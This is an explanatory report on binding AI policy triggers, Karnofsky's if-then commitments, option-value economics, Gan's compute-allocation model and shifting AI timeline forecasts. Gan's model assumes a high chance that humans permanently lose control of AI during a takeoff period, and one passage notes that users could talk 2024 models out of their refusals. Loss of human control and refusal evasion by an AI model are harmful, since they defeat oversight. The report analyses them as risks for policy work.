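# Binding AI Policy Triggers and Changing Capability Forecasts

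## What is a policy trigger, and how can one depend on a forecast?

A policy trigger is a condition that lawmakers or a company write down in advance and that requires a stated action once it is met. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two from a single week of American AI policy. The White House's SI Force (SI stands for superintelligence) gave the companies that build the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test a model before its release and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The deadline for hiring auditors arrives whether or not AI has advanced, as does the starting date fixed in a statute. The power to block a model can be used only after a test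 result justifies it, which might happen in a month or never.

Both rules commit their makers before the facts are known. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and ban "superintelligence" permanently, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such people are divided partly because they disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, how anyone will recognise them, and what will work against them.

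### Four kinds of trigger

A date trigger takes effect when a calendar date arrives. The date's arrival is public and indisputable, so a company that dislikes the date can only ask whoever set it to move it. Dates can end rules as well as start them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would have frozen state laws on AI development and imposed audits on large developers, and both provisions would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. Whoever picks a starting date makes the strong assumption that the danger will not come much earlier, and that the required safeguard will exist and still make sense by then.

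A compute threshold takes effect when a developer uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), to train a model, rather than on a set date. The European Union's AI Act contains one, and so did an executive order of President Biden's, which his successor revoked in January 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, point out that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and so has time to prepare. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking. An outsider without access to data-centre records has little evidence with which to dispute a figure. A compute threshold also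 depends on the assumption that training compute will remain a proxy for capability, although better algorithms keep reducing the amount that a given capability requires.

Capability triggers depend on what an AI system can do, rather than on a stand-in for it. They go off when tests show that the system has a specified ability. The developer, an outside evaluator or a government agency usually runs the tests, which can't happen until the model exists. These triggers are much easier to dispute than a date, because people can argue about both the test and the wording. The Frontier Act of July 2026 would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is more a matter of judgement than of test scores. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities",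 as WLRN reported, and lawyers could argue over that phrase for years. Who settles such a dispute depends on the drafting. Under a bill that the AI developer Anthropic circulated in Congress, only the Department of Commerce could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A capability trigger works only if people can name the dangerous ability in advance and a test can detect it.

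An effect trigger is activated when a measured consequence, such as unemployment, passes a set level. American unemployment insurance offers a model. A bill summarized by Senator Bennet's office (2025) would give a state's jobless workers 13 more weeks of benefits when average unemployment over three months, in the state or the nation, reached 5.5 percent. It would do the same when the national average was at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month level of the preceding year. Lawmakers have begun to apply such triggers to AI. Senator Ron Wyden's 2026 bill would lengthen benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment hit 8.5 percent, and a House bill would tax AI companies by usage at a rate that rises with unemployment, as described in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

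The economist Jonathan Gruber argues that with automatic rules of this sort, "you resolve uncertainty" at little extra cost. MIT Technology Review's *Unemployment pay, guaranteed* (2022) reports that he and his colleagues simulated state labour markets from 1996 to 2019 and found total benefits very close to what Congress had approved after recessions anyway. That evidence concerns ordinary recessions, where the harm is lost income and the remedy is money.

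Government statisticians measure the unemployment rate, and few people contest it, but it is harder to establish whether AI caused a rise. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would make employers report AI-related layoffs and hiring, on the premise that lawmakers lack reliable data (National Law Review, *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026). Of the four kinds of trigger, effect triggers require the least foresight about what AI systems will be able to do. But they work only if harm builds up slowly enough for a response to help after the harm appears in the statistics. That is a reasonable assumption for lost wages, but an engineered epidemic would probably spread too quickly.

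### Karnofsky's if-then commitment

The best-known account of the capability form is Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches capability X, the developer or state will apply safeguard Y or stop until it can. Karnofsky, who credits the term to another paper, had worked on the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, before companies published the first policies of this kind in late 2023.

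Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. In his main example, a model has crossed the tripwire when its advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. This person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The safeguard then requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

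The hard part is evaluating whether a model has reached the tripwire and therefore needs the safeguard. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacked the model. Nobody can run this experiment, since it would involve making and releasing weapons. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless proxy, or have a human expert play the part of a future model and turn the transcripts into quicker tests. Most evaluations in 2024 were simpler and checked whether a model could answer questions about chemistry and biology.

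A model that fails such easy tests is very unlikely to be able to coach a novice through building the weapon, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. One such test would have the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as building the weapon. If a model did well even on that, there would be no practical way left to rule out the capability, and Karnofsky wrote that the developer should then arguably act as if the model might well have it.

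The scheme appeals politically because, unlike a fixed date, it requires no agreement about when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year, and expensive safeguards with them, can sign the same commitment as someone who thinks they will never arrive and expects to pay for little more than testing. But choosing the tripwires still requires forecasts. One of Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire is that the capability "might emerge relatively soon", and another is how much damage it could do, with catastrophes above $100 billion as one benchmark. He describes the choice of tripwires as educated guesswork for the companies to refine as they learn. A company that wants its security ready in time must also estimate when its models will reach the tripwire.

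### Open and silent forecasts

A rule can openly depend on a forecast. Suppose a legislature required licences from 2030 because an expert panel expected that by then AI systems would carry out major cyberattacks without human help. If the experts later changed their minds, everybody could see that the reason for the date had weakened.

Few AI laws name a forecast in this way. Most of the dispute concerns unstated forecasts, where someone chose a threshold because they expected it to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework addressed mainly to the US government, is unusually frank about this. It proposes duties for large developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and says that the thresholds rest on "our current understanding" of what potentially dangerous models require. It concedes that this requirement may fall over time, and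 that a capability threshold may then make more sense. A statute that included only the compute figure would depend on the same prediction, but would not warn readers that the prediction may become outdated.

The limits people propose show how much these predictions differ. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit any model trained with more than a specified amount of compute. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes about five years. Some of the gap may come from different appetites for risk, since two people with identical forecasts could still choose different limits. Readers can't tell from the number alone whether forecasts or risk appetites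 explain the difference, which makes an unstated forecast hard to dispute or update.

Effect triggers can also depend on a forecast. An unemployment rate of 8.5 percent is a sensible signal of AI's damage to jobs only if that damage is broad enough to raise the national rate. Losses concentrated in a few occupations might never do so.

### How a trigger goes wrong

A trigger can fire when the danger is absent (a false alarm) or fail to fire when the danger arrives (a miss). Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. Karnofsky deliberately accepts this tradeoff by proposing a "buffer", so that the safeguard becomes due when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

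A buffer allows for response lag, the time between a trigger firing and the safeguard being in place. A trigger gives useful warning only if it fires at least that long before the danger arrives. Legislation can add an initial delay. Most measures in the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in 2026 that early policy action was "at least a year out of step" with progress in AI. He has a stake in how the rules turn out, but the growth in training compute supports his complaint. If compute doubles every six months, it grows eightfold in 18 months.

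Whether a trigger has any effect depends on whether it is binding, meaning that someone other than the party that made the commitment can enforce it. A company's own framework is binding only to the extent that law or contract makes it so, and Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. Mandatory rules can be weak too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that would require a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. The office could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation overran a deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as the office had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time.

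A commitment is locked in when it is hard or impossible to undo after it has proved wrong. Lock-in differs from bindingness, because a binding rule can still be easy to correct. The EU's AI Act is enforceable law, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that it lets the European Commission update the compute threshold without full parliamentary approval. By contrast, undoing a ban that its sponsors call permanent would require a new act of Congress.

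A trigger may need its timing, its measure or its remedy corrected. Amodei's 2025 forecast may be an example of wrong timing. He said that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, and in 2026 CBS News reported that economists had yet to see major displacement. The five years have not passed, but a tax timed to the early end of his range would have begun before the problem it was meant to pay for.

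If a trigger measures the wrong thing, the danger can grow while the measured number stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that they all attach duties only to training, not to inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. A developer can therefore get more capability by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, without adding to the computation counted under the law. Raising or lowering the threshold would not fix this, because inference would still not be counted.

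A remedy can be wrong even when the trigger fires on time and on an accurate test. Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that users could talk models out of their trained refusals, so a rule that prescribed refusal training as the safeguard would have required something that didn't work. State Senator Michelle Hinchey, who wrote the New York reporting bill, first wanted a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. She told the National Law Review that she dropped it because she had no clean answer to where the money would go. People who agree that the danger is serious also disagree about the remedy. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, would allow the authorities to block the training or use of models that are too capable for their safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Casar replied the same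 night that the country needs a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Different institutions can correct different errors. A legislature can postpone a date if it can get a majority in time. A regulator can change a threshold or replace a measure if the law allows it to. But if a trigger misses a dangerous model and the developer publishes its weights, neither can recall the copies. Judging a trigger in advance therefore means asking which of its possible errors could be undone, and by whom.

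## When does irreversibility favour committing early, and when waiting?

An irreversible error does more harm than one that a later decision can correct. Economists capture part of this difference with option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. The idea goes back to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry.

Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 10, in any unit of money. If left alone, the valley is equally likely to prove worth 4 or 14. Its average worth is 9, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours building at once, for an expected gain of 1. But suppose a survey will establish the valley's worth within a year. A government that waits will build only if the valley is worth 4, for a gain of 6, and will otherwise leave it alone and gain nothing. Its expected gain is therefore 3.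 The option value is the difference of 2, minus the cost of a year without the dam.

The argument depends on two assumptions. Flooding must be irreversible, because a government that could drain and restore the valley for free would lose nothing by building early. The survey results must also be available before the final decision, whether or not anyone has started to build. If there is no new information after a year, or if building is the only way to get it, waiting has no option value.

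Both sides of the AI debate can use this reasoning to argue for waiting until society knows more. People who fear AI see the release of a dangerous model as the irreversible step to delay, while those who fear regulation see the statute that way.

### Two irreversibilities

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998, published in a journal in 2000) explains why irreversibility can favour either waiting or acting early. The owner of a coal plant that has to install scrubbers cannot get the money back if acid rain turns out to do little harm. This sunk cost is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years after emissions fall, and a damaged ecosystem may never recover. Acting now prevents damage that later action could not reverse, which Pindyck calls a sunk benefit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it can lead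 policymakers to act too early or too late.

In Pindyck's basic model, a government can pay a one-time sunk cost to end emissions of a pollutant for good. It knows how much damage each ton does this year, but future damage drifts at random, so the government never finishes learning. In the valley example, by contrast, the survey settled everything at a known time. Pindyck thought his version suited problems like global warming, where he saw little sign that the uncertainty would ever resolve.

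The government should act once the damage per ton reaches

threshold = γ/(γ − 1) × (the threshold under certainty).

Here γ is greater than 1 and falls as uncertainty grows, so more uncertainty raises the threshold. If damage is as likely to drift up as down, γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), where r is the discount rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the damage. With a discount rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, γ is 2, which doubles the threshold.

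In Pindyck's numerical example, ending emissions of 300,000 tons a year costs $2 billion, and each ton does $20 of damage a year. Without uncertainty, the government should act if annual damage exceeds $16 a ton, so under ordinary analysis it would act now. With uncertainty, the threshold is $32, so the government should wait. The option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, more than the $0.5 billion net benefit of acting at once. If volatility is 40 percent, the threshold rises to almost $60.

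More lasting damage lowers the threshold. In the example, 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. If none disappeared, the same formula would give a threshold of about $21. Pindyck also let the government cut emissions in steps, and found that greater uncertainty made the first step smaller.

In all of Pindyck's models, more uncertainty meant more delay, because adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, whereas waiting another month adds only a month's pollution. The assumption about waiting is the weakest step in applying the result to AI. A month without a rule may usually do little harm, but it could do nearly all of the harm if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model that month. Pindyck conceded that treating every cost of a policy as sunk "may be extreme".

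The answer depends on the assumptions. Pindyck reports that Charles Kolstad studied a government that makes two decisions about a permanent pollutant and learns more between them. If the policy has no sunk cost, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start, which agrees with Arrow, Fisher and Henry. If the cost is even partly sunk, faster learning could favour either more or less pollution at the start. *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988) found that irreversibility normally favours a smaller policy than a short-sighted planner would choose, but that a larger one can be justified when the policy's benefits grow over time. The benefits of a safeguard against increasingly capable AI systems might well grow in this way.

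### A worked example

Suppose that a safeguard costs 10 and that dangerous AI will arrive by a certain date with probability p = 0.3. If it arrives, it causes harm of 40 unless the safeguard is already in place, in which case it causes none. We can use these hypothetical figures to compare three policies.

With no rule, the expected cost is 0.3 × 40 = 12. A date trigger puts the safeguard in place whatever happens, so it costs 10.

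Suppose the capability trigger's test misses 30 percent of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of cases without danger. Suppose also that the response lag after a correct alarm allows 8 units of extra damage.

- If the danger arrives, the cost is 18 when the test catches it and 40 when the test misses it: 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 40 = 24.6.
- If the danger does not arrive, the only cost is that of false alarms: 0.2 × 10 = 2.
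- The expected cost is 0.3 × 24.6 + 0.7 × 2 = 8.78, or about 8.8.

The capability trigger has the lowest expected loss of the three, but not by much. With a perfect test and an instant response, its expected loss would be 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is 7 less than the date trigger's. Errors and lateness reduce that advantage to 1.2.

If the forecast probability is p, the capability trigger has an expected loss of 2 + 22.6p. This equals the date trigger's loss of 10 when p is about 0.35, and above that the date trigger is better. When p is below about 0.11, having no rule is best. A forecaster would therefore have reason to change policy after moving from 30 to 40 percent, but not from 15 to 30 percent.

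Now suppose the developer can recover half the safeguard's cost if the danger turns out to be absent, perhaps by giving its security staff and computers other work. The date trigger then costs 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5, and the capability trigger costs 7.38 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 5 = 8.08. The date trigger is now cheaper, although the forecast is the same. It leads to an unnecessary safeguard 70 percent of the time, against 14 percent for the capability trigger, so recovering half the cost reduces its total far more. The date trigger is now cheaper whenever p is above about 0.22.

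The table adds two more changes to the original case, one in the test's accuracy and one in the safeguard's quality.

| Expected cost when p = 0.3 | No rule | Date trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Half the cost recoverable if there is no danger | 12 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Test misses 50 percent of dangers instead of 30 | 12 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Safeguard prevents only half the harm | 12 | 16 | 13.0 |

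How easily a safeguard can be undone and how accurate its trigger is matter as much as the forecast. A date trigger suits a safeguard that is easy to undo, while a capability trigger suits an expensive, permanent one if there is a good test for the capability. If the safeguard works badly, having no rule can be the best choice.

"No rule" here means that nobody ever acts. A government that decided when the time came would do better than that if it acted promptly, but whether it would act promptly is a question of credibility. The example also assumes that everyone knows the costs and error rates, but nobody knows the miss rate of a test for a capability that no model has yet had.

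### Adopting a new technology while learning about it

The information in the example comes from a single test. In economists' models of AI, it builds up over time, and the conclusions depend on where it comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI when it may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown time. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old technology.

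A planner should move a sector to the new technology only when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the product of the believed probability that a disaster is coming, the rate at which it would arrive, the chance that the sector gets stuck with the technology, and the harm from being stuck. The believed probability falls as time passes without a disaster. If it starts at 30 percent, and a coming disaster would arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year, it falls to about 14 percent after ten years without one. The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and the others should follow at an increasing pace as confidence grows.

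Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this result to cases where the damage is both large and proportional to productivity.

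Private firms would adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If the government can't tailor taxes by sector, it may help to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. The policy trigger would then end a restriction instead of starting one.

The model's weakest assumption is that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mainly for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. But several years without serious incidents from weak AI systems may be little evidence about the stronger systems that follow, in which case confidence should grow more slowly than in the model. If people learn mostly by using the technology, slow adoption also delays the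 learning. According to the literature review in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models in which society learns from adoption generally favour faster adoption.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning, with evidence about whether a technology is good or bad coming from scaling it up and from the passage of time. A firm can increase the technology's scale but never reduce it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either gains more than society does from a good technology or suffers less from a bad one. Since the regulator can't be sure what the firm knows or wants, it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

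They prove that a speed limit achieves this. At each date the regulator caps the scale at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and it moves the cap as evidence arrives. The cap constrains a firm that wants to scale up faster. A firm that stays below the cap does so because it sees value in waiting for possible bad news, and society, which has more to lose, benefits from that caution too. Among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. The regulator commits to a method of setting the cap, so the cap can still change.

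This is a strong result in favour of adjustable limits, but it leaves the regulator with the hardest task, which is to forecast how likely the technology is to be bad and how evidence about it will emerge. The regulator needs both forecasts to calculate the right path. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap perfectly. It includes only one firm, so no competitor can overtake that firm while it waits.

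### Gan's model of safety research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a different commitment, in which a regulator can require a laboratory to devote more of its compute to safety. The laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

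The risk of catastrophe at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is the level of capability, speed is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h is the risk of spending a month at a given level of capability, and k is the risk of moving up to the next level. A slower laboratory spends more months at each level, which adds to the total from h and leaves the total from k alone. It also has more time to build up S, which reduces both.

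Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time to learn. Gan proves that moving a constant share of compute from capability to safety research increases total risk if safety knowledge isn't growing and more safety research wouldn't make it grow. Gan borrows the distinction between the two kinds of risk from Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who showed that faster development can lower total risk when standing still is dangerous.

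In Gan's model, a regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe but may not delay any capability by more than 12 months. In the main case, customers may also lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. If the laboratory takes compute from customers and holds the safety share at about 15 percent throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and cuts that share to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, the chance falls to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. Under an if-then commitment, by contrast, the safeguard becomes due only when an AI model nears the tripwire. If Gan is right, the research behind the safeguard should come well before that.

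Gan then asks what happens if the regulator has to commit before it knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible versions of the safety technology, which differ in features such as how productive the research is, how well its findings carry over to stronger models, and whether the danger continues after the takeoff period. In three of them, safety work also advances capability. The regulator picks a single fixed division of compute for all 13. Gan measures the regret from this choice, meaning how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than if the regulator had known the true version and chosen accordingly.

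In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, the regret is at most 0.28 percentage points. A rule's cost to customers and the delay it causes do not depend on how well the safety research works, so the regulator knows in advance which rules keep both acceptable. The best choice among those rules changes little between versions.

The regret is much larger when safety work also makes AI more capable. It reaches 5.9 points in Gan's lead case and between 7.2 and 10.7 points across a dozen variations of the model's other assumptions. The safety work makes capability advance faster than the regulator planned for, so the rule causes less delay and customers lose less. A regulator who had known this would have demanded more safety research. This overlap is quite plausible, since methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful.

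A fixed rule can be dangerous even when its regret is small. In one version where the danger continues after the takeoff period, the chosen rule leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, and knowing more would barely have helped. Committing also gives up the chance to adjust the division of compute along the way. The comparison doesn't measure any loss from this, because even the better-informed regulator has to choose a constant division.

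The most serious limitation is that Gan's regulator, though unsure how safety research works, knows how long the takeoff period will last and how dangerous each stage will be. The finding therefore doesn't apply to a law that rests on a mistaken forecast of when danger will arrive. When Gan tries other levels of danger, the advice about where to take the compute from stays the same, but the benefit changes a great deal. The same loss of services removes 24 percentage points of risk if the original danger is 75 percent, but only about 2.4 points if it is 5 percent. Whether that reduction is worth losing 11.5 percent of customers' services depends heavily on the forecast, but Gan's regulator takes the size of the loss as given.

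Gan names a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as the closest earlier work. In it, racing firms or a central planner choose once how to divide resources between speed and safety. A model with a single decision can capture this tradeoff but not the value of waiting, because no one can decide again after learning more.

### Does the asymmetry of costs favour acting early?

Some people argue that governments that are unsure when dangerous AI will arrive should plan for it to come early, because preparing too late could be catastrophic, while preparing too early merely wastes some money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out the case for and against this view.

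The case for committing early is that transformative AI could arrive in the early 2030s, before governments are prepared. Developers might then deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and a country without a coherent strategy could fall behind its rivals. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, the early spending will still have paid for evaluation facilities, technical staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

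The opposing case is that premature rules do real damage, which is hard to see because nobody can count the research projects that never began. Compliance costs favour large companies over startups. Barriers to open-source development can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and restrictions can hold back defensive uses of AI. The asymmetry argument can also justify almost any precaution, however expensive, because people can always point to a possible catastrophe.

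The cases for and against early preparation consider different policies. The case for it is based on the cost of evaluation facilities and staff, which keep much of their value if the forecast is wrong. The case against it is based mostly on the cost of restrictive regulation, much of which is irreversible. Someone could consistently accept the asymmetry for the facilities and reject it for the restrictions.

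If the harm in the worked example is 400 instead of 40, a date trigger has a lower expected cost than no rule whenever p is above 2.5 percent, and than the capability trigger whenever p is above about 6 percent. Two people who put p at 10 percent and 60 percent would then both choose the date trigger. The argument therefore holds when the possible harm is so large compared with the cost of the safeguard that most disagreements about the forecast don't change which policy is best.

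But this holds only while the cost of acting early stays small. If the rule costs 100, p has to exceed 25 percent before a date trigger beats no rule, just as in the original example. And if the safeguard prevents only a fraction of the harm, adopting it early is worthwhile only when p × that fraction × the harm exceeds the cost. A law requiring the easily evaded refusal training of 2024 would have done poorly on this test, however large the danger. The asymmetry may justify acting early, but it doesn't help in choosing a safeguard.

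Sarma and colleagues accept the argument from asymmetry for security, but not in general. On security, they would have governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building evaluation facilities too soon. More generally, they recommend actions that would be useful under many forecasts, and want policymakers to state openly when a policy makes sense only under one. For jobs, they would wait for measurable effects before making payments, but would set up the benefit systems beforehand because this takes years of legislative and administrative work.

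They give no figures for either side, so their advice depends on the judgement that preparation is cheap and lasting. They also concede that if artificial general intelligence arrives within one to four years, as some AI company leaders expect, events may overtake much of the preparation they describe.

In the worked example, with p = 0.3 and the original harm of 40, eliminating the response lag saves 0.3 × 0.7 × 8 = 1.7. Halving the miss rate as well brings the total saving to about 3. A government could therefore gain by spending less than about 3 on better tests and a faster response, without committing itself to the safeguard. At p = 0.1 the same improvements would be worth only 1, so the value of preparation also depends on the forecast.

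## How often do AI forecasts change, and does that weaken the case for fixed commitments?

In the worked example, moving the forecast from 30 to 40 percent changed which policy was cheapest. Published forecasts of advanced AI have moved by more than that, once within three months. But they concern different milestones, and people who quote them often switch between milestones, so each series should be read separately.

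### The record since 2016

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2016 the researchers' combined answers gave this a 50 percent chance by 2061, and in 2022 by 2059. The date then moved to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the survey of December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

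The surveys also ask when machines will be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question. That date has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. But it is still 56 years later than the 2042 date from the same survey, and the organisers say they can't fully explain the gap. A legislator who asks when researchers expect human-level AI could therefore get either answer.

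The 2042 figure was also based on answers that were 21 months old when the organisers published it in September 2026, Portfolio reports. Only about 10 percent of the invited researchers replied. Those who work at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But between August 2025 and July 2026, its date for an easier milestone, which the site calls "weakly general AI", moved sixteen months later, from April 2027 to August 2028.

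The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, revises its forecasts most often. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its forecasters moved their dates later that same year. Eli Lifland's median for an AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2031 in April to 2035 in November, and Daniel Kokotajlo's went from roughly 2027 to 2030. Many others did the same. According to Wiblin (2026), the first reasoning models made short timelines popular early in 2025, and opinion then shifted to longer timelines than before those models came out.

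In 2026 the group reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An August update moved the dates slightly earlier still.

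A larger change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company that had reached this milestone would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

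| Forecast and milestone | Earlier date | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: machines better and cheaper at every task | 2059 (2022) | 2047 (2023), 2042 (December 2024) |
| Researchers: every occupation automatable | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023), 2098 (December 2024) |
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | April 2027 (August 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Kokotajlo: automated coder | late 2029 (December 2025) | mid-2028 (April 2026) |
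| Lifland: automated coder | early 2032 (December 2025) | mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo: superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

None of these milestones has clearly arrived, so nobody can score the forecasts yet, but shorter-range forecasts are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. He sits on the panel and chose which questions to discuss.

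Most of the panel's forecasts underestimated how quickly AI abilities would improve. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI systems reached 40 percent a year before that and 94 percent by September 2026. Most of the panel expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The superforecasters underestimated progress more than the AI experts did. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd finds that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

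The worst miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not finished validating it. A year before the announcement, a quarter of the LEAP experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent.

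Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. A trigger date based on the panel's view of AI abilities would have come too late, while an unemployment trigger would not have been met, as most forecasters would have predicted. The panel has also remained cautious about the long term. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

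### The measurements move too

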